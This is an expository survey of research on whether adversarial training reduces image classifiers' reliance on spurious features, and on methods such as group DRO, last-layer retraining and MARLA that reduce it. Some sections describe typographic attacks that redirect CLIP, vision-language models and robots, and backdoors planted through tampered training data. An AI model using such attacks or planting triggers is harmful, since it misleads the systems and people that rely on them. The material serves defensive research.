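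## Does training against attacks reduce reliance on spurious features?

Adversarially trained classifiers often score badly on benchmarks that test unfamiliar settings, but these scores don't establish whether adversarial training is the cause. The training could plausibly help or hurt. If attacks exploit spurious features, a network that learns to resist attacks should rely on those features less. But a spurious feature may be harder to alter than a core one, and adversarial training would then push the network to rely on it more.

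### The causal argument

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, argue that adversarial vulnerability originates in spurious correlations. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Everything that shapes an image X falls into one of two categories: content C, which determines the label Y, and style S, which covers the rest, such as texture. The main part of the graph is

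S → X ← C → Y

Content and style are independent, so style alone carries no information about the label. Once the image is known, they become dependent, because both contributed to it. Suppose a dark patch in a photograph could be a black bird or a shadow. Shadows and black birds are unrelated in general, but once you have seen the patch, learning that there was a shadow makes a black bird less likely. A network can therefore score well on ordinary test images by learning how style and label are related in such images.

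To connect this with attacks, Zhang and colleagues break the prediction down by style:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s), summed over every style s

A successful attack has to change one of the two factors. A perturbation too small to notice can hardly change the style, so they conclude that it must exploit P(Y | X, s), the association between style and label. If they are right, adversarial training should weaken a network's dependence on that association.

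They built a training method on this idea. It adds a second classifier, which predicts the label from an estimate of the image's style, and trains the network to make that prediction correct on both attacked and ordinary images. Without these additions, the method is the same as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the additions raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 83.6% to 80.4%. For a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.6% to 51.6%.

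These gains are only weak evidence for the causal claim. The method has no labelled examples of style, and estimates it from the part of the network's internal representation that the main classifier does not use. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their networks relied less on any identifiable spurious feature. Their graph also treats style and content as independent, which rules out correlations like the one in Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label across the dataset. Under the graph, waterbirds would be no more likely than landbirds to appear on water.

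Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, modeled each image as a collection of many patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ears, and many others contain a weak, non-robust feature that looks like noise to people. Li and Li proved that, in this model, a two-layer network learns mainly the non-robust features under standard training, and that adversarial training suppresses those and strengthens the robust ones. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN agreed with the theory.

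However, both kinds of feature in this model predict the label reliably, so neither is spurious. An ocean background is large and hard to alter, so it is more like the cat's ears than the noise. By the same reasoning, adversarial training might increase a network's reliance on it.

### Why adversarial training can increase reliance

Moayeri and colleagues showed mathematically how this can happen. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of normally distributed features. Only the core features affect Y, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. The model is trained to minimize its squared error after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed by a budget ε.

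An attacker can shift a weighted sum by at most ε‖θ‖q, where θ is the list of weights. The q-norm is the "dual" of the norm that limits the attack, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ2 attack therefore goes with the ℓ2 norm of the weights, an ℓ1 attack with their ℓ∞ norm, and an ℓ∞ attack with their ℓ1 norm. The best attack pushes the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong, which makes the squared error

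(|Y − prediction| + ε‖θ‖q)²

Averaged over the data, this comes to

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

Here σ² is the average squared error without an attack, and it is lowest when the model uses only the core features, with the correct weights. The constant c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36, makes the expression equal σ² when ε is zero. The term ε‖θ‖q is the attacker's contribution. Training can lower it by shrinking the norm of the weights, even if this means using spurious features.

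Suppose Y = x₁ + W, where the core feature x₁ has variance 1 and the noise W has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the training data, the spurious feature x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁, so weights of (½, ½), which use both features equally, give the same predictions as weights of (1, 0), which use only the core feature. But the ℓ2 norm of (½, ½) is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, instead of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can therefore change the core-only prediction by 0.5 but the split prediction by only 0.35, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features.

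Under an ℓ∞ attack, splitting the weights does not help, because the attacker can move both features by the full 0.5. The prediction changes by ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5, as before. Using the spurious feature helps only if its scale is larger. If x₂ is three times x₁, a weight of ⅓ on x₂ alone gives the same predictions, and moving x₂ by 0.5 changes the prediction by only 0.17.

| Attack with ε = 0.5 | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Largest change in the prediction | Average squared error under attack |
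|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| ℓ1 | (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | (½, ½) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ | (½, ½) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| ℓ∞, with x₂ three times as large | (0, ⅓) | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The weights that make the split model more robust to attack also increase its error when the correlation breaks, even if nobody is attacking it. If x₂ becomes independent noise with a variance of 1, the core-only model still has an average squared error of 0.01. The split model's error becomes ½x₁ − ½x₂ + W, and its average square is ¼ + ¼ + 0.01 = 0.51.

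Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model used only core features, the attacker would use the whole budget to perturb them, leaving the spurious features intact and making them better predictors. Likewise, if the model used only spurious features, the core features would become better predictors. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the model ends up using both kinds, and it uses the spurious ones more as the budget grows.

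They confirmed this numerically in a model with two core features and three spurious ones. They measured reliance on the spurious features as those features' share of the sum of squared weights. Under ℓ1 attacks with a large budget, this share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, for example 60% if six out of ten features are spurious. When they disrupted the correlations, performance dropped more for models trained on all the features than for models limited to the core ones.

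The paper acknowledges limits to its theory. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as a bird and its background roughly do. It does not cover a colour cast, which affects the same pixels as the bird. The theory also describes the weights that adversarial training would ideally reach with unlimited data, and networks trained on limited data may end up with different weights.

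### Tests on ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in practice, using twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used one ResNet18 and one ResNet50 for each of five ℓ2 attack budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Stronger training greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, from 75.8% for the standard ResNet50 to 56.1% for the one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget.

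Moayeri and colleagues first compared two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C corrupts an object and its background alike, which leaves the correlation between them intact, while ObjectNet breaks that correlation by showing objects in unusual settings. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks, but the corresponding ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts specifically when those shifts break spurious correlations.

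The ObjectNet result is less conclusive than it looks because ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as their surroundings. The ratio may also be lower simply because a network is less accurate. If a shift lowers every network's score by 1 on the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used, a network with 76% ordinary accuracy drops to 38% and one with 56% drops to 20%. The ratio is then 0.51 for the first network and 0.35 for the second, even though both lost the same amount on that scale.

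ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds than the standard networks, as did five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The ResNet50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50. Lower ordinary accuracy cannot easily explain this, since a less accurate network has fewer correct answers to lose and these percentages are relative to each network's starting accuracy.

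On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the opposite one was larger for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the standard network of the same design. The gap grew almost steadily with the attack budget. Moayeri and colleagues kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, so that the networks would stay robust. The gap might therefore have grown because the networks had lost detail about the birds, leaving the background as the better remaining cue. Relying on the background would still cause errors on a waterbird in a forest.

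Another test added noise to different parts of a picture to measure how much a network relies on each. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network relies mainly on the object. In RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training reduced networks' relative sensitivity to the object. In Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 classes, only ℓ2 training did so consistently. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale in the larger dataset, where a slight change may make a background typical of another class. This would fit their ℓ∞ theory, but they did not measure that scale.

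In five other network designs, an ℓ2-trained network also relied more on spurious features than its standard counterpart. Wide ResNet50s showed the same overall trend, and training with the largest ℓ2 budget increased their background gap by half. But some of the wide networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had smaller gaps than the standard one. Under the theory, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks can ignore a spurious feature, but the theory does not explain why this training would reduce a reliance that standard training had produced. Moayeri and colleagues do not settle the cause, but note that lower ordinary accuracy may contribute.

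Training against small changes also does not seem to stop models from relying on misleading writing. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* tested versions of CLIP on 1,000 photographs of objects with the wrong name physically attached, for instance on a sticker. CLIP models hardened against attacks scored 31.6%, below ordinary CLIP. Maps of the image regions behind each prediction suggested that the hardened models still used the writing. A sticker changes the picture far more than the attacks in training were allowed to, so it is not surprising that the training did not protect against it.

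### When a spurious feature protects a network

The same study also tested the connection in the other direction, by adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to every pixel's red or green value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five greener, and the rest got the opposite tint. In the most skewed version, 95% of the images had the usual tint for their class. The researchers then trained ResNet18s on these images in the standard way and tested them on images tinted in the same proportions.

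Networks trained on images whose tint correlated more strongly with the class were more accurate on ordinary test images, as expected, since the tint helped predict the class. Their advantage was up to four times as large under attack. Varying the images' brightness instead of their tint gave a similar result.

The size of the tint probably explains this. It changes a colour value by about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so an attacker limited to the typical 8 steps cannot turn a reddish picture into a greenish one. If the tint reliably narrows an image down to one of five classes, the attacker's main chance is to push the prediction towards one of the other four.

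Backgrounds had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues trained the twenty networks further on ImageNet-9, using either backgrounds that matched the object's class or random ones, and attacked each network on test images of the same type. Matching backgrounds improved both ordinary and robust accuracy, and in nearly all cases improved robust accuracy more. This benefit depends on the correlation holding at test time. If every tint in the test set were reversed, the same cue would lead the network to the wrong group of classes even without an attack.

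These results contradict CausalAdv's general claim, because that claim gives no reason to expect that adding a spurious feature would make a network more robust. A narrower claim could still be true. Faint textures and compression traces may be spurious and easy to alter, and adversarial training could remove a network's reliance on them while increasing its reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they studied may differ from those that earlier researchers blamed for adversarial vulnerability.

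### When adversarial training helps

Whether adversarial training reduces reliance on a spurious cue can depend on the cue's strength. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a different pattern to the images of each CIFAR-10 class, changing every pixel value by an amount β. They then trained networks with a fast form of adversarial training that computes each attack in a single gradient step. When β was below the attack budget ε, the networks ignored the patterns, since an attacker could cancel them. When β was above ε, accuracy reached 100% because the networks used the patterns and ignored the photographs.

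For β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, they also compared standard training with multi-step adversarial training based on PGD. They tested each network on photographs with the correct class's pattern, on the original photographs, and on photographs with another class's pattern. The standard network was almost perfect with the correct patterns, no better than chance on the original photographs, and close to 0% accurate with the wrong patterns. The network trained with PGD was more accurate with the correct patterns than without them, but it did better than chance on the other two tests. In this case, adversarial training reduced reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it. An attacker can shrink a pattern of size 8/255 to 2/255, so the network had to use information from the photographs as well.

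When β was close to ε, the single-step method lost all its robustness against stronger attacks, even at budgets where it worked well on the original images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe this collapse as a shortcut that lets a network use the easy patterns without learning the harder features that robust classification needs.

Wang and colleagues (2026) studied similar conditions mathematically, using a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Ordinary adversarial training is difficult to analyse because the attacks and the network keep changing in response to each other. Their simplified version has two stages:

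1. Train a linear classifier on ordinary data.
2. Use its weights to make one attack on every training example, and train a new classifier on the altered data.

They compared the two classifiers on balanced test data, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time. Three quantities determine the outcome. The number ζ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, while m₁ and m₂ measure how easily a classifier can separate the two values of the core and spurious features. Before the attack, the accuracy of the best classifier on examples where the features agree is

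Φ( (m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

and on examples where they disagree, the plus sign in the numerator becomes a minus. Here τ measures reliance on the spurious feature. It is 0 if the classifier ignores the feature and 1 if the classifier treats it as though it were always right. With m₁ = m₂ = 1 and τ = 0.5, accuracy is 91% when the features agree and 67% when they disagree, so the average on balanced data is 79%. With τ = 0 it would be 84% on both.

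Wang and colleagues found that ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on balanced data when the training data is only moderately biased, for a wide range of m₁ and m₂. When the bias is severe, they help only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature is easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can make the classifier worse. The researchers found no consistent benefit from ℓ2 perturbations.

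Comparing averages gives a rough idea of why training against ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature also has size 1, but it points towards the correct label in only 70% of examples and away from it in the rest, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.2 moves both features by 0.2 against the label. The core average falls by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, while the spurious average falls by half, from 0.4 to 0.2. Training against the attack therefore favours shifting weight towards the core feature.

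Now suppose the spurious feature has size 2 and is right 95% of the time. Its average falls only from 1.8 to 1.6, a smaller proportional loss than the core feature's, so the attack makes it more useful relative to the core feature. An ℓ2 attack instead moves each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. If the original classifier relied mostly on the core feature, the attack weakens that feature most and pushes the new classifier toward the spurious one.

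This analysis might explain why some of Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞ networks relied less on backgrounds than standard ones, but this is hard to check because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background or a bird is in real images. Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions only on artificial two-dimensional data, although they got similar results when they replaced the two stages with ordinary adversarial training. Their ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 was also very small compared with the feature averages, which were between 0.5 and 3, so the benefit may not extend to stronger training.

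### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training can also make a network rely on the wrong features by teaching it to ignore the right ones. An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse of the usual kind, in that someone changes what the picture shows but the classifier's answer stays the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, first demonstrated the problem in networks with standard training. They built an image classifier that loses no information as it processes a picture, so they could run it backwards. They took the 1,000 scores that determine the network's answer on ImageNet from one picture, combined them with the rest of its final representation of another, and reconstructed the image that would produce this mixture. The reconstructed images looked like the second picture, yet the network gave them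 exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A gradient-based search produced similar images for a ResNet152.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise. It rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label, but not for using all the relevant information in the image. A network can therefore rely on a few highly predictive features and ignore the rest, much as Shah and colleagues' networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. To counter this, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from the unused part of the summary, while training the network to make that classifier fail. The network then has to move the relevant information into the part that determines its answer.

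Adversarial training can make the problem worse, as Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. This training trains a network to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a training image. If ε is large enough for a change to turn the image into a member of another class, the network learns to ignore that change too.

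Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often changes within a perturbation budget alter the label that people give to MNIST digits. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, people's labels changed in 37% of cases with the automatic method and 88% with the changes made by hand.

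They then tested classifiers on the automatically altered digits that people read differently from the originals. The adversarially trained network in the table used a perturbation budget of 0.3 during training.

| ℓ∞ change to the digit | Standard network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but every robust classifier tested did worse than the standard one, and networks trained with larger budgets did worse than those trained with smaller ones. Even training with budgets below 0.1, at which the digits remain easy to read, increased this kind of error.

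One of the networks had a robustness certificate guaranteeing that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof was correct, but the 87% counts as accuracy under attack only if the original labels are still right after the change.

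Tramèr and colleagues use spurious features to explain how such a network can still do well on ordinary test images. In their model, the core feature is +½ or −½ and always determines the label. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large. But people tidy data when they assemble a dataset, for instance by centring and straightening the digits, and in the tidied data the spurious feature might match the label about 95% of the time. A budget of 0.6 can reverse the sign of the core feature, from 0.5 to −0.1, but can only reduce the spurious feature from 1 to 0.4. A network trained with that budget can therefore succeed only by using the spurious feature.

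In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the core feature was the robust one, so adversarial training favoured it. Here the spurious feature is larger and more robust, so the same training favours that feature instead. MNIST may contain real features of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset and survives changes of up to 0.4, though it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

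If people know which properties should not matter, they can vary them during training. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. But when the perturbation budget was large, these networks still did worse than a standard network.

The usual budgets for photographs are much smaller than 0.4 and are rarely large enough to turn one object into another obviously. But some slight alterations do change an image's true class, and Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to find them in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* Adversarially trained networks did very badly on the altered images because they had become insensitive to the changes. They were also less confident and less accurate on training images that were close to their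 altered versions. Yeats and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features are meaningful and recognisable to people.

The norm of the attack used in training may affect how many features a network ignores. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes evidence that ℓ∞ training makes networks depend very unequally on different parts of an image, which leaves them less reliable when random noise or an obstruction affects the parts they use. Moayeri and colleagues' formula suggests that this happens because an ℓ∞ attack penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which tends to reduce many of them to zero, whereas an ℓ2 attack favours spreading the weight over correlated features. An ℓ2-trained bird classifier might therefore add the background to the features it already uses, while an ℓ∞-trained one might stop using faint details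 of plumage and depend on whatever large features remain, whether of the bird or of the water behind it.

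## Can an attacker exploit a spurious feature, and does removing it help?

An attacker who knows which spurious feature a classifier relies on may be able to fool it without computing a perturbation or having access to the network. For example, if water in the background makes a bird classifier predict "waterbird", a photo of a landbird beside a lake may be enough. Adversarial training and robustness certificates offer little protection, because a new background changes the image by more than any usual perturbation budget ε.

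### Misleading words and backgrounds

The best-known attacks of this kind use written words. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Words in a picture often name what the picture shows, as on packaging and shop signs, so reading them probably helped CLIP match pictures with captions during training.

These typographic attacks still work on recent models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) calls them a significant risk for CLIP and the many vision-language models that use it to process images. According to the review of earlier work in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), text in a scene can override or redirect a model's reasoning and can change what a robot does.

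Defences are improving. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* identified the parts of CLIP's image network that respond mainly to written words and altered them without retraining. This made CLIP much better at recognising objects with misleading labels, and several larger models answered more questions correctly about pictures with misleading text. *QuISE* (2026) proposes another defence for vision-language models. However, text is harder to remove as a cue than a background because many of these models also have to read.

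Attackers can also combine cues. In UrbanCars, a dataset with two classes of vehicle, both the background and a nearby object are spurious features. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 4% with groups based on the background, 14% with groups based on the object, and 0% with groups based on both. CLIP was right only half the time overall, which is chance level for two classes, so it may have had trouble telling the vehicles apart in any setting. RoboShot, an earlier correction method, raised worst-group accuracy to 14% for the background and 20% for the object but left it at 0% for both together. The paper's own method raised accuracy for the combined groups to 81%. A correction that helps against each cue separately may still fail when an attacker uses both.

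Worst-group accuracy limits how well a classifier can do against such an attacker. Suppose the attacker can choose the background but not the bird. The classifier withstands the attack only on birds it gets right on every available background, so its accuracy under attack can be no higher than its accuracy on the hardest background. If 64% of waterbirds on land get the right label, an attacker who can put waterbirds on land will succeed on at least 36% of them. Methods that raise worst-group accuracy therefore also defend against this attack, provided the attacker uses a cue that the method dealt with.

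### Backdoors and rare correlations

A backdoor is a spurious correlation that an attacker creates on purpose. The attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger pattern occurs with a chosen label. For example, a small coloured square might appear only on pictures labelled "airplane". The trained network then behaves normally on ordinary pictures but tends to classify pictures with the square as "airplane".

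Similar correlations can arise by accident, even from a single picture. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) cites a classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to every picture with a pink background.

Yang and colleagues tested how few examples a classifier needs to learn a spurious feature. They added a fixed pattern to some training images of one class, leaving the labels correct, in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, each with at least 50,000 training images. Their spurious score was the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, adding it to three training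 images significantly raised the score on every dataset, and in some cases one image was enough.

Patterns with a larger ℓ2 norm were easier to learn. The correlation between a pattern's norm and its average score was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. Simple networks could learn a small pattern in one corner from fewer than 100 examples, but the ResNets hardly learned it.

It took more training examples to make the network give wrong answers than to shift its probabilities. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images of other classes, accuracy began to fall noticeably once the network had trained on about 10 to 100 marked images. Large patterns also lowered the accuracy of networks that had never seen them in training, so only the drop beyond that is evidence of a learned correlation. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3%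 for all the networks on CIFAR-10, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Natural cues had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs with labelled settings such as "autumn" and "grass". They removed every training image with a certain setting, then put back a few from a single class. They counted how many test images from other classes in that setting the network misclassified as that class. Putting back ten images, less than 0.02% of the training data, significantly raised this number in five of nine trials.

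Their theory, which covers only linear regression, explains why so few examples can matter. When marked examples are rare, the pattern's effect on the model's output is approximately

r · pR / (1 + pR)

Here p is the share of training examples with the pattern, R is the pattern's squared size divided by the variance of the noise in the same part of the input, and r is the average amount by which the core features alone fall short of the correct output. If R is 10,000, marking one example in 10,000 gives half of the maximum effect r, and marking one in 1,000 gives 91% of it. A pattern that stands out clearly from the noise gains most of its influence when only a small share of examples contain it. If the core features predicted the output perfectly, r would be zero and the pattern would have no influence.

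Removing such a correlation after a classifier has learned it is difficult. Yang and colleagues continued training for another 70 passes through the data without the marked images, but the spurious scores stayed about the same. Penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs during training lowered the scores but did not eliminate the effect.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that rare spurious correlations might cause some adversarial examples. For example, if a few training pictures of frogs happened to share a faint pattern, an attack might reproduce that pattern. They did not compare the patterns they had added with the perturbations that attacks find, which would have tested this idea. They also cite a 2020 finding by Weng and colleagues that making a network more robust to adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable to backdoors, which suggests that at least some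 adversarial examples have another cause. This fits Moayeri and colleagues' results on backgrounds, since a large trigger is as hard to erase within a small perturbation budget as a background is.

### Group DRO

The main methods for reducing reliance on spurious features differ in how much people must know about the features beforehand. Group DRO requires a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training image. Its objective is

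min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss on group g ]

To train a network with this objective, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Take a training example and calculate the network's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
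3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

If η is 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, while a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in training until the network improves on them.

Group DRO often fails if the network can memorise its training images. The loss then approaches zero in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves the method nothing to correct. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a spurious feature for hair colour, group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

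Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO but only 21.3% for standard training. A network that cannot fit every image has to make some errors, and under standard training, errors in the smallest groups add the least to the average loss.

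Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. After a wider search for settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for standard training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Simply drawing training images equally often from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%.

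### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network, but most of the benefit may come from its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a simpler method:

1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest unchanged.
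3. Assemble a small set of images with the same number from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with an ℓ1 penalty that reduces many of its weights to zero.

They repeated the last step ten times with different balanced sets and averaged the weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Only the images used to train the new last layer needed group labels.

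The method works because the network had already learned useful features of the birds during standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by putting the birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images but 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary ones. All these networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some of the bird features there.

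Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited Shah and colleagues' evidence that networks ignore complex features. They trained networks, without ImageNet pretraining, on images with an easy digit on top and something harder underneath, such as another digit or an item of clothing. When the easy digit always predicted the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet training a new last layer could recover the harder feature with high accuracy for both digits and clothing. With CIFAR-10 photographs underneath, this worked well only if the easy digit failed to predict the label on at least a few training images. A network can therefore compute a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

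*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly found that group DRO did not make the core feature much easier to recover from the network. Retraining the last layer of the best group DRO networks did not improve them, which suggests that group DRO had already combined the networks' features in nearly the best way.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that last-layer retraining does not eliminate every spurious correlation. One possible reason is that a single feature may respond to both the bird and the background, and changing its weight cannot separate the two.

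### Methods that need no group labels

People can label groups by a spurious feature only if they know about it. Several methods try to avoid this requirement by using the network's own mistakes. Just Train Twice, or JTT, trains a network, notes which training images it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those images. If the first network relied on the background, many of the images it got wrong should show birds on the wrong background.

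JTT still depends on its settings, which researchers have usually chosen by checking worst-group accuracy on labelled groups. Gourabathina and colleagues compared methods tuned with and without group labels. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when tuned with the labels but only 71.2% without them, hardly better than standard training. On heart patients' records, JTT tuned without the labels scored 67.2% on the worst group, far below the 93.3% of standard training.

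Their own method, MARLA, also looks for mistakes but limits how much it changes the classifier. It sets aside a fifth of the training data and gives each of those examples a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If γ is 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. MARLA then finds the few directions in the network's feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and trains a correction that uses only those directions. On Waterbirds, MARLA scored 90.1%, while a version that could change the whole last layer scored 82.0%.

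| Method | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and choice of settings | 63.7% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and choice of settings | 63.7% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | New last layer and choice of settings | 74.9% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
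| JTT | Choice of settings | 69.1% | 86.7% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| JTT | None | 69.1% | 71.2% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| DPE, an ensemble method | None | 69.1% | 91.0% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MARLA | None | 69.1% | 90.1% | Gourabathina and colleagues |

The "before" column gives each study's own result for standard training on Waterbirds. These results differ by up to 11 points, so gaps of a point or two between methods from different studies mean little. Gourabathina and colleagues also took the figures for DPE and for JTT with group labels from earlier papers, whose starting points may have differed.

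Methods that rely on a model's mistakes need training examples that break the correlation. A planted trigger that always occurs with its label causes no mistakes in the training data, so these methods have no obvious way to find it. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that tampered data can mislead MARLA and that MARLA cannot recover a feature the network never learned.

Another approach is to search for the spurious features directly. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, used a vision-language model to caption the training images and collected the nouns and adjectives. For each combination of a class and a word, they calculated

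spuriousness = tanh | log( accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it ) |

Zheng and colleagues score each word in image captions by how much a network's accuracy on a class differs between images whose captions mention the word and images whose captions don't. If the network correctly classifies 98% of waterbirds whose captions mention water and 60% of the others, "water" scores 0.45; equal accuracies would give 0. They group images with similar scores, train the network to distinguish these groups within each class, and balance the groups during training. They repeat the process because correcting one shortcut may increase reliance on another. The method outperformed earlier ones on five datasets, but it may miss compression traces or a faint trigger because captions are unlikely to mention them.

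*ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches the network's internal features instead of captions. On Waterbirds it learned two directions. The images closest to one had land backgrounds, and those closest to the other had water backgrounds.

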